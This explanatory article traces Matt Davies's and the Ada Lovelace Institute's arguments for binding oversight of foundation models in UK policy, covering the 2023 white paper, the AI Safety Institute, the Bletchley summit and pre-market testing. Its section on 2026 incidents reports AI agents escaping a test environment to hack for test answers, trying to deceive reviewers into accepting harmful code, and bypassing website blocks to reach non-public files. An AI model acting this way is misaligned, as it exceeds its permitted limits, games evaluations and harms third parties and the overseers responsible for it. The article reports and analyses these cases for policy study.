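# Matt Davies on oversight of foundation models and frontier AI in UK policy

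## Who is Matt Davies, and how did the UK govern AI models in 2023?

Matt Davies is a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London that studies how data and AI affect people and society. As its UK Public Policy Lead, Davies argued that the government should hold the companies building the most capable AI models to binding rules instead of relying on their promises. Davies developed this argument in 2023, when the UK government was putting large sums into studying these models but declining to legislate for them.

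Davies worked for the Labour Party as an adviser to members of the shadow cabinet, the opposition's counterpart to the government's ministers, and as a researcher for the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who then spoke for the party on science and digital policy. They were also on the team that produced Labour's 2019 manifesto, according to *Matt Davies*, the Open Data Institute's profile of its former staff member. Davies was Senior Policy Advisor at that institute, which does research and advocacy on how organisations use data, until December 2022. They then joined the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada from here on). The job there was at least as much advocacy as research, since it involved leading Ada's "influencing and engagement strategy" on UK rules for data and AI, according to *Matt Davies*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

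Davies was still UK Public Policy Lead in July 2023 and later became Ada's Economic and Social Policy Lead, covering what widespread AI use means for public services and institutions. Neither the Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of Davies nor *Matt Davies*, a profile from the Bennett School at Cambridge, gives an exact date for the move. The change matters because Labour won power in July 2024 with a promise to legislate on the most powerful models, and Davies's colleagues made most of Ada's later statements about that promise. Davies's own writing moved towards ownership and market power. In *Code Dependency*, an essay on Labour's AI strategy, Shearer and Davies warn that the party's approach risks reinforcing technology monopolies.

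The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up Ada in early 2018 with the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK and several others. The foundation also funds Ada.

### One model, many regulators

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. "General-purpose AI" means much the same thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (2023) contrasts it with narrow AI, such as a bank's system that can predict whether a borrower will default but cannot chat to customers. By July 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 powered Microsoft's Bing Chat, the language-learning service Duolingo Max, a Khan Academy tutoring tool and an assistant for blind and partially sighted people. The companies behind such products typically use the model through an application programming interface, which lets their software send it requests.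 They can often fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, but they cannot fundamentally change it. A fault in the model can therefore affect every product built on it at once, and the firms selling those products may be unable to fix the model itself.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There is no agreed boundary, and it moves as each new generation of models replaces the last. The computing power used to train a model is often used as a rough measure of its capability because it can be measured. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history by researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the term became common during 2023. It appealed because a government could limit its rules to a handful of potentially dangerous models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied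 that this would centralise power and focus attention on speculative national security risks. A rule for frontier AI covers a few new systems, whereas a rule for foundation models can also cover less advanced ones already built into everyday software.

Neither kind of model fits the UK's system of regulating by sector. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority oversees finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medicines and medical devices. These regulators usually deal with AI at the point where a firm in their sector uses it. Suppose a lender and a recruitment agency both buy chatbots built on the same model, and the model invents facts. The financial regulator can act against the lender. Recruitment has no comparable regulator, though general laws on data protection and equality still apply. The company that trained the model is best placed to fix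 the fault, but it may be beyond the practical reach of everyone involved.

### A framework without new law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans for AI on 29 March 2023. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy), asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
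- how they work should be open and explainable to a suitable degree
- they should treat people fairly
- somebody should govern them properly and answer for them
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right

Regulators would have no legal duty to follow the principles at first. The government expected to introduce a duty to have "due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time, but said it might not do so if the voluntary approach worked. A central government team would monitor risks that cut across sectors. The government planned no new AI regulator and did not expect to widen any existing regulator's remit.

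The government reasoned that risk depends on use. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, pointed out in the foreword that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. Donelan added that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. This argument is quite persuasive for leaving medical advice to a medical regulator, but much less so for the underlying model. The government more or less admitted this in the same document, where it wrote that large language models (foundation models that work mainly with text) were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

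The government identified this gap but declined to fill it, saying that specific action on foundation models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. It also worried that holding developers too responsible for what other companies did with their models would hold the industry back. That concern has some merit when deciding who should pay when a product goes wrong, since a developer cannot foresee every use. But it does not explain why developers should be free to withhold information from the government about how they built and tested their models. The white paper did suggest one way to keep the government informed, a possible legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

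Ritchie and colleagues record that Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords' committee on AI, called the plan "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators. He also complained that it would leave AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed.

The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. Its aims were largely industrial at first. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers spoke of "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption of safe and reliable models, and pilots in public services, and they described the Taskforce as a joint venture of government and industry. In June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair, the emphasis shifted to safety research ahead of that autumn's international summit. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian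 Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* added that AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, though no law required them to provide it.

### What Davies and Ada asked for

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its reply to all this, *Regulating AI in the UK*, on 18 July 2023. Davies is the named author of the full report, with "substantive contributions" from colleagues Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve, and a shorter briefing under the same title lists Davies as the contact. It is fair to treat the report as Davies's work, but Ada took sole responsibility for the recommendations, so not every line should be read as Davies's personal opinion.

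Davies drew on two roundtables, desk research, three research papers commissioned by the government's Office for AI, and a nationally representative survey by Ada and the Alan Turing Institute. Roundtable participants included DeepMind, Hugging Face, the Trades Union Congress, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the survey, 62% of people said that laws and regulations guiding the use of AI would make them more comfortable with it. The survey covered 17 types of AI technology, including systems that inform hiring or decide welfare benefits, so the result is better evidence for regulation in general than for any particular rule for model developers.

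The most concrete evidence came from the law firm AWO, which Ada commissioned to examine three hypothetical cases: software that manages workplace shifts, a mortgage lender that analyses applicants' biometric data, and a chatbot built on a foundation model that advises people claiming benefits. AWO found middling protection for the mortgage applicant, who could at least complain to a free ombudsman, but thought a regulator was very unlikely to prevent the harm to the benefits claimant. Although only the benefits case involved a foundation model, the weak protection seems to be due more to the lack of a dedicated benefits regulator than to the type of model. The claimant might have been no better protected if the chatbot had used older technology.

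The report draws three tests for the government's plan from this material. The first, coverage, is whether the five principles would apply across the whole economy, including areas such as recruitment and policing where oversight is patchy. The second, capability, is whether regulators have the powers, money and staff to apply them. Foundation models matter most to the third, urgency. The government did not expect a first version of its framework until mid-2024, and Davies wrote that by then risky new models would be "well-integrated into everyday products and services" and bad practices harder to undo.

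Foundation models were hard to regulate for several reasons. A model is far up the supply chain from the product that causes harm, and rules written for one use can't cover its many uses. Developers also release models in very different ways, from internal use only to free download, and a regulator has much less control over a model that anyone can download. The size of the companies adds to the difficulty. According to the report, the share of people with AI doctorates who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and a single small regulator probably could not easily challenge the firms that hired them.

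About half a dozen of the report's 18 recommendations deal directly with this problem. Ada wanted ministers to set aside parliamentary time immediately for a foundation model law. It asked them to explore giving regulators a common set of powers, including powers over developers before a product reaches the market, and to clarify who is liable when something goes wrong along the supply chain. In the meantime, it suggested reviewing how far existing data protection, equality and intellectual property law could apply to these models, since it thought many models' compliance was "questionable". It also wanted the Taskforce to start building expertise inside government, with a public record of AI failures, tests for harmful behaviour and regular monitoring of computing power. It doubted that a publicly funded rival to GPT-4 would be worth the cost.

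The most detailed proposal was mandatory reporting. The Ada Lovelace Institute imagined introducing it in stages, starting with the access that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered, then using contracts with developers, and finally imposing legal duties. Companies would tell the government when they began a large training run. They would also give it the results of their own audits, information about their supply chains and access to their training data. The institute wanted these duties to cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK, not only "frontier" ones, because it considered that term hard to define or measure and likely to shift.

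The 18 recommendations are fairly cautious. Five of them, including the one on powers over developers, open with "explore", "consider" or "review", and none calls for a company to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

Davies was more pointed at the online launch, telling the audience that the government was "largely reliant on external expertise from industry" to understand both general trends and particular models. PoliticsHome reported the remarks in *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy*. Davies accepted that dialogue with industry would always be important, but saw a danger in "over-optimising regulation to the needs and perspectives of incumbent industry players". The headline's stronger word, "dictate", came from Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour shadow minister. Robert Buckland, a Conservative former justice secretary, also said that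 the government should not talk only to the larger players.

A government spokesperson answered that the government's approach was "proportionate and adaptable", that it would step in further where it saw risks, and that it had put £100 million into the Taskforce. Only the Taskforce addressed the charge of dependence on AI companies, and in July 2023 it was still very new. Davies's description looks accurate for that time. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had met Sunak in May, and the white paper said that many regulators might lack technical AI expertise. It is harder to establish whether the dependence had actually shifted policy in those companies' favour, and Davies claimed only that there was a risk of this.

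### From Taskforce to AISI

The government then built some expertise of its own. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and, in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, made it a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models by testing what they can do and how they behave, do basic safety research, and share what it learned. The government promised to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the need continued. The technology department kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own capabilities.

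AISI met much of Ada's July request for in-house analysis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said that it moved "as quickly as a tech startup" and ran large-scale tests as soon as it had access to a model. This praise comes from a company whose models AISI tests, though Clark also admitted to having expected such a body to go badly wrong. Ministers said explicitly that AISI was "not a regulator" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. They also did not adopt Ada's proposal for mandatory reporting. AISI needed access to frontier models to do its work, but the UK government said only that it would "seek" the same access that companies had pledged to the Taskforce.

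## What did Davies want the 2023 AI Safety Summit to deal with?

Davies wanted the summit to treat AI safety as covering the full range of harms from AI, including those that ordinary systems were already causing. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made this argument in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* on 7 September, three days after ministers published their objectives for the summit. Sunak's government had called the meeting for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park.

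### Four kinds of harm

"AI safety" had no settled meaning in 2023. Davies and Birtwistle suggested grouping the harms it might cover into four kinds:

- accidental harms, where a system fails or acts in a way nobody expected, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications
- misuse harms, where somebody uses a system maliciously, for example to generate misinformation with ChatGPT
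- supply chain harms, which come from the way companies make AI, such as poor working conditions, environmental damage and improper use of personal data
- structural harms, where AI changes society, politics or the economy, for example by concentrating a market in a few companies' hands

They thought a global safety regime could reasonably cover all four, and compared AI with medicines, air travel and food, where safety rules also sustain public trust. The comparison suits accidents and misuse well, but it fits structural harms less well. One of their questions about food was whether it would stay affordable, which most people would call economic policy. A definition this wide does little to help a two-day summit decide what to discuss first.

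Davies and Birtwistle thought the evidence of biased systems was strong, but they listed mass unemployment alongside "existential" risks to humanity as harms that were difficult or impossible to prove. They opposed a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks. They wrote that it would in practice exclude every existing system and focus attention "only on challenges that remain speculative".

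### Why "frontier" looked like a poor target

Davies and Birtwistle repeated Ada's earlier objection that the frontier had no agreed boundary, and added that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use qualified. Andrew Strait, another Ada colleague, had already dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. In the definition quoted there from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, frontier models had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. That would exempt every model already on sale.

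The government chose a slightly wider definition later in September. The definition in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, plus a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The authors had feared that all existing systems would be excluded, but this definition included the best models on the market and excluded most older and simpler systems.

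Davies and Birtwistle's deeper objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a boundary. Ada's research suggested that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, not only on its capability. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting, particularly if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects. A laboratory test might show that software for sifting job applications runs reliably, but not whether an employer's use of it is fair.

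They also asked who should decide which harms are significant, and wanted trade unions, consumer groups and organisations representing marginalised people at the summit and in any later international body, possibly with a formal role in making or scrutinising policy. Their reason was that a meeting without the people most affected could easily overlook harms or choose remedies that create new ones. Women, for example, suffer most of the harm from deepfake pornography, while poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mainly affect low-income workers in the Global South. Including such organisations is a good way to find and rank harms that people are already experiencing, but it is less useful for a danger that nobody has experienced yet, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon.

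### Shared tools, then law

Davies and Birtwistle denied that broad and narrow safety work had to compete. They argued that testing systems before release, holding companies accountable along the supply chain and involving the public would all help to manage several kinds of risk at once. This is convincing for legal duties, since a rule that makes developers disclose how they built a model helps an investigator of discrimination as much as an investigator of cyberattacks. It is less convincing for staff and money, because experts on biological weapons can't easily switch to auditing recruitment software, and a testing body with a fixed budget has to choose between the two kinds of work.

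Davies and Birtwistle thought many harms were best dealt with while a company was developing a model. Governments found this stage hard to influence because the leading developers were in a few countries and often withheld detailed information. Davies and Birtwistle accepted voluntary agreements as a start and welcomed those that developers had already made with the UK and US governments. But they wanted governments to make such commitments mandatory "swiftly", though they didn't suggest a date. Governments would do this first through contracts and then through law, as Ada had proposed in July, with strong penalties.

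### What the summit produced

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint statement with the European Union on the first day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives some support to both sides of the argument over scope. The signatories called human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". But they also said that "particular safety risks" arose at the frontier of AI, and their agenda for further work, which included research and future summits, dealt only with frontier risk.

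More of Davies and Birtwistle's argument appears in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It reports that participants agreed that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing harms. Some pointed out that certain risks depend on context, so testing has to continue once a model is in use. Several said voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". The government listed these last two points among more ambitious ideas for later meetings, not as steps to take "swiftly".

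While the summit was still going on, the Ada Lovelace Institute and eleven other organisations and experts signed a reply, Ada's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They urged governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones, including compulsory independent testing and penalties for breaches. They wanted evaluators to examine AI where people use it, and to ask whether a task needed AI at all. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, which fits the authors' claim that the two camps could want the same tools.

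The signatories admitted that they were a "limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports that more than 100 unions and civil society groups had called the event a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, partly because it left workers out. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, had shared some of these worries but was more positive afterwards. In PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, he said the range of people and issues was much broader than expected.

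Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, clarified the government's position on bias when he gave evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether unacceptable bias by an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He also described a demonstration by AISI researchers at the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when it received cues that the person asking was working class. But he called the question of whether this was a safety issue "semantics", and said that opinions differed widely on how far bias should count as one. Davies and Birtwistle had won much of the argument about what "safety" could mean, but the government still put catastrophic risk first.

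### The case for a narrower focus

The government wanted the summit to concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It argued that other processes were already dealing with bias, misinformation and automation. This was reasonable internationally, since the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. At home, the government pointed to its March white paper, which made no regulatory changes, as the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards objected.

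Time was also short. Clifford told MPs that developers would probably release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment behind GPT-4, and that even the developers could not predict what these models would be able to do. A government with a few months to prepare might reasonably start with the harms that would be hardest to reverse.

The best argument for a state laboratory to specialise comes from AISI's founding paper, in which the UK government said that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university or a charity can test a model for bias, but it can't check the model's answers against classified information about weapons. This is a strong reason for the laboratory to specialise, but it doesn't settle what "safety" means or which harms Parliament should legislate on. AISI itself began with a broad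 remit. Its four early testing priorities included societal impacts such as biased outputs and privacy harms, and it planned to build on work by Ada, among others.

### From "safety" to "security"

That remit narrowed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Ministers said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". They also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI for fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That may be true of most of its staff's work, but it does not match the founding paper.

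Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, Davies's former employer, who by then chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle said other parts of the department were handling bias, through a competition for technical solutions and work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy). Loss of control stayed within AISI's remit, since Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

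Birtwistle, not Davies, responded for Ada. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms AISI was dropping. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights scholar Mando Rachovitsa went further, arguing that AISI now dealt only with security. This is too strong, because in spring 2026 the AI Security Institute published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and announced joint work with Microsoft on "societal resilience". Even so, the change weakens the claim that broad and narrow safety work need not compete, since ministers took bias out of AISI's remit when they wanted it to do more on security.

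### "Speculative" after the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, acted outside the limits their operators intended. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems to find the test answers.

AISI had its own incident a week later. In ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive people into accepting harmful code, but a human reviewer refused it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. It explains that staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible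 by legitimate means.

In June, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, a model looking up public health statistics found ways around blocks on an Australian government website and reached non-public files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

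It was defensible to call loss of control "speculative" in September 2023. AISI reports that this kind of goal-directed deception had been "largely theoretical" until recently. The word no longer fits, because loss-of-control incidents have now been reported. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges the UK to use its G20 presidency to secure international safeguards against loss of control. The incidents are still a long way from a catastrophe, and AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. But they suggest that Davies and Birtwistle underestimated how quickly evidence could arrive, and that the government was right to build a body to look for it, an investment they had welcomed.

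The incidents also complicate their point about context. Internet access and missing filters clearly mattered, as they would have expected, but so did capability. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. All 19 actions in its exercise came from two advanced models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, while the other five took none in 44 runs. The numbers are small and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, but the results give some support to watching the most capable models especially closely. Because these agents did their damage during testing, checks that began only at public release would have come too late.

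Much of the 2023 argument still holds. Davies and Birtwistle defined accidental harm as a system "acting in unanticipated ways", so their broad definition already covered an agent that breaks into a website while looking up statistics. The incidents also don't make biased hiring software any less harmful. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) found that British politicians are still divided over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophe. That November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining the harms first in its list of gaps in UK policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

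The case for making developers accountable has become stronger. According to Albanese's account in Hall (2026), *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, and then used a generic public email address.

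## Why did Davies say that voluntary safety testing needed legal powers behind it?

Davies and two colleagues argued that testing AI models achieves little while a company can refuse the test or ignore the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute published their article, *Safety first?*, on 17 May 2024, the week before the second AI summit, held in Seoul. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, credit the article to Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle. AISI was then six months old and could test an unreleased model only with the developer's agreement.

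The UK government had presented AISI's testing as a first step that would later inform regulation. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted that regulation urgently, because "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". An Act of Parliament would require companies to get a regulator's permission before selling their products, as with medicines. Davies's July 2023 report had not proposed this. Ada took a firmer position later that year, when Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed an approval gate for foundation models in another of its reports, *Safe before sale*.

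### What a test can miss

The article drew on research that the Ada Lovelace Institute published two months later as *Under the radar?* (2024). Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew reviewed the literature on model evaluation and interviewed 16 experts between December 2023 and April 2024. Four worked for AI developers and four for independent evaluators, and most of the rest were academics. The sample is small, and the independent evaluators would gain business if testing became compulsory. Admissions by the developers' own staff are stronger evidence, and one employee described a culture of wilful ignorance in which some companies avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them to account if flaws emerged later.

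Davies and colleagues gave three reasons why a good test result might mean little. The first is that developers can game the tests. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions used to compare models, and a developer can train a model on the questions it will face. A company that runs its own tests can also choose the ones that make its models look good. AISI avoids some of this by keeping details of its methods secret. But the temptation to cheat grows with the penalty for failing, so legal powers could make gaming worse. Jones and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles contained software used to cheat on emissions tests.

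Davies and colleagues also feared a "bait-and-switch", where AISI tests one version of a model and billions of people get another. This can happen without any company intending it, because developers routinely adjust their models after release and their customers fine-tune them. Small changes to a product built on a foundation model can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features.

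Their most basic objection, which Davies and Birtwistle had raised before the summit, was that a model's safety depends on how it is used. A test of GPT-4 reveals very little about the overall safety of an app built on it. For example, a model that drafts good notes for a doctor might do harm when a patient asks it about chest pain. The point is weaker for a skill such as breaking into computers, which laboratories can measure fairly directly by having a model attack a simulated network. Davies and colleagues accepted that laboratory tests were valuable, but said they didn't "provide the full story".

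Thirteen of the 16 interviewees told Jones and colleagues that an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways for testers to think of them all.

### Access on the companies' terms

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI pre-release access to their latest models. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it for their newest models. They took this from press reports and didn't name the three. By July, Jones and colleagues were more cautious, writing that press reports suggested AISI had "faced challenges" in getting access. They quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark, who called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had reportedly shared its latest model with AISI since then,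 but it was unclear whether the other companies had done the same, or how early.

Even cooperative companies usually gave AISI only limited access. Testers could send a model prompts through an application programming interface and read its responses, but they couldn't inspect its training data. Without that data, it is hard to judge whether a model might have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. It is also hard to tell whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it.

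If AISI found a serious danger, it could not stop the release, demand more tests or insist on a particular safeguard. Davies and colleagues called this the "central problem", and better access would not have solved it.

### The powers and what they would cost

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted Parliament to give AISI and the sectoral regulators two main powers. The first was to compel companies to hand over their models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labour practices. The second was to block a model or product that appeared too unsafe, or take it off the market. They gave voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud, as their example of a product to block.

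They also wanted AISI to work with sectoral regulators on ways to test products where people use them. AISI could start with the government's own pilots, such as the AI Red Box tool, and study their effects on the staff who used them. This follows from their point about use and needs much less new law than a power to block models. But they admitted that this work was "furthest from AISI's existing comfort zone".

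They said an established safety regulator costs more than £100 million a year, and thought that regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year. The real gap is wider than the difference between these figures, because AISI pays for research and grants but doesn't have to license products or take companies to court. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would bring AISI's budget to about £106 million a year. Ministers have therefore been more willing to pay for testing than to make it compulsory.

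Davies and colleagues suggested that fees or levies on industry might cover the cost, as they do in finance and medicines. Smakman and Davies (2024) looked at the drawbacks that October in *New rules?*, a longer study comparing UK regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. It drew on commissioned case studies, 28 interviews and three roundtables. Some interviewees said that industry fees gave companies leverage over their regulator. The medicines regulator, which gets most of its money from industry, was under pressure to approve drugs faster. The problem could be worse in AI, where a handful of companies would pay most of the fees. A compulsory levy would probably be safer than a fee for each application, since the regulator would get the same money whether it approved or refused a model.

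### One model under two systems

Suppose a US company has finished training a general-purpose model called Harbour. Under the voluntary system, it gives AISI two weeks to send Harbour prompts. AISI's staff get the model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, and they tell the company. The company may add a filter, delay the launch or decide that the risk is exaggerated, and AISI can only try to persuade it. Two months after the launch, an update weakens the filter. Meanwhile, a British start-up has fine-tuned Harbour into a chatbot that advises patients whether to see a doctor, and AISI has never tested the chatbot.

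Under the system Davies and colleagues proposed, the company must provide Harbour, its training data and its documentation as a condition of operating in the UK. AISI finds the same fault, but now a regulator can delay the release until the company has fixed it and AISI has checked the fix. The health regulator tests the start-up's chatbot with methods developed with AISI, and can withdraw the chatbot if it gives patients dangerous advice.

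The update is harder to deal with. Davies and colleagues had warned about companies changing a model after testing, but they didn't say how large a change should require new approval. A developer can't reasonably wait weeks for permission to make each small correction. But if updates were exempt, the company could weaken Harbour's filter as easily as before.

### How far does the medicines comparison go?

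Davies, Strait and Birtwistle compared the voluntary system to testing a new drug against standards set entirely by its manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse it. The comparison is fair in that AI companies had the final say. Smakman and Davies explain that in UK medicines law, the regulator's main leverage is authorisation. A company can't sell a drug without it, so it runs the trials that the regulator expects. These generally have at least three phases, from small trials on healthy volunteers to trials on large groups of patients. The regulator judges the results by agreed measures, such as how many patients survive or whether their tumours shrink.

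A drug trial can produce a clear answer because it concerns a particular disease and a particular group of patients. Davies and colleagues acknowledged that a general-purpose model has no equivalent. This somewhat weakens their argument, because they used the comparison with medicines both to explain why tests of AI models reveal so little and to explain why a regulator should be able to refuse a model after testing it.

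Ada's own research shows the same tension. Jones and colleagues ranked three ways governments could use the evaluations of the time. Exploring risks in general was the most viable, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then deciding whether a model could go on sale. An unreliable test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Even so, they wanted regulators to be able to block models that appeared unsafe, and were confident that more investment would solve many of the problems.

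Davies argued that legal powers would help to produce better tests. The May article made this point briefly, and *New rules?* adds a historical precedent. Britain tightened its drug testing after the thalidomide scandal of the 1960s, without waiting for a perfect system, and has revised the rules since. Smakman and Davies found that gathering evidence "often requires regulation", since companies may not produce or share it otherwise. This is a strong argument for compulsory access, which would improve the tests and do little harm if they turned out to be poor. It is a weaker argument for compulsory approval, because a poor test could then keep a useful product off the market.

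If safety depends on use, approval of a general-purpose model can't certify that it is safe. It could certify something narrower, such as that the developer had handed over the required information, that the model had stayed below a set limit on certain dangerous tasks, and that its safeguards had held up against a set amount of expert attack. Some of this can now be measured. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. A regulator that demanded perfect safeguards would approve nothing, so someone would have to decide how much protection was enough, which Jones and colleagues call "ultimately a political question".

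Approval makes more sense for a finished product than for the model underlying it. One of their interviewees suggested learning from aviation, where regulators define safety for each category of aircraft rather than for all aircraft. A regulator could similarly approve a chatbot for advising people on benefits without approving the underlying model for other uses. A power to stop a model's release after a bad test result would be easier to justify than a certificate after a good one, because a test can reveal a danger but can't rule one out.

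In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies also warn about poor monitoring after approval. They cite an estimate that about 90% of harmful drug reactions in the UK go unreported. In a European study of cancer medicines, companies failed to complete 47% of their required follow-up work on time. Poor monitoring would probably matter even more in AI, because models, unlike pills, often change after approval. Smakman and Davies therefore wanted regulators to have powers to demand information and investigate harm after release.

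Approval can also favour large companies. Small drug developers often sell their discoveries to bigger firms that can afford the trials. Smakman and Davies asked legislators to consider the same risk in AI. This risk is awkward for Davies because he has also criticised the power of technology monopolies. They acknowledged that medicines and AI were not equivalent, and claimed only that regulating one offers lessons for regulating the other.

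### Would developers bypass Britain?

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle addressed the risk that strict rules would lead a company to launch its model elsewhere but not in the UK. They said the UK could impose its access rules alone, as a condition of entering "a market of nearly 70 million people", but they also made it a priority to align with the US and the EU.

Their reply is reasonable for documents and supervised testing, which cost a large developer little compared with losing British customers. It is weaker for training data, which companies guard closely, and weaker still for a power to block models. The 70 million figure is also the size of the population and doesn't show how much it spends on AI. Five months later, Smakman and Davies described the UK as "a relatively small AI services market" beside the US and the EU. They noted that drug regulators in smaller countries tend to follow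 decisions made in larger ones. They didn't think this was a reason for weak rules, since companies would have to meet American and European standards anyway. But it does suggest that Britain would struggle to hold back a major model alone for long.

Control over market access also gives Britain little protection against some of the dangers AISI studies. If a developer kept a model out of the UK, British patients would be safe from its bad medical advice, but criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals.

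A further problem is that a regulator can't recall copies of models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Blocking a closed model might therefore give Britain only a few months to repair its defences, unless other countries controlled downloadable models as well.

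### What AISI's record shows

Voluntary access has worked better than Davies and colleagues had reason to expect in May 2024. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It now tests leading models before release, and it says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access" to how they develop their models. That openness might be hard to compel by law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation increase.

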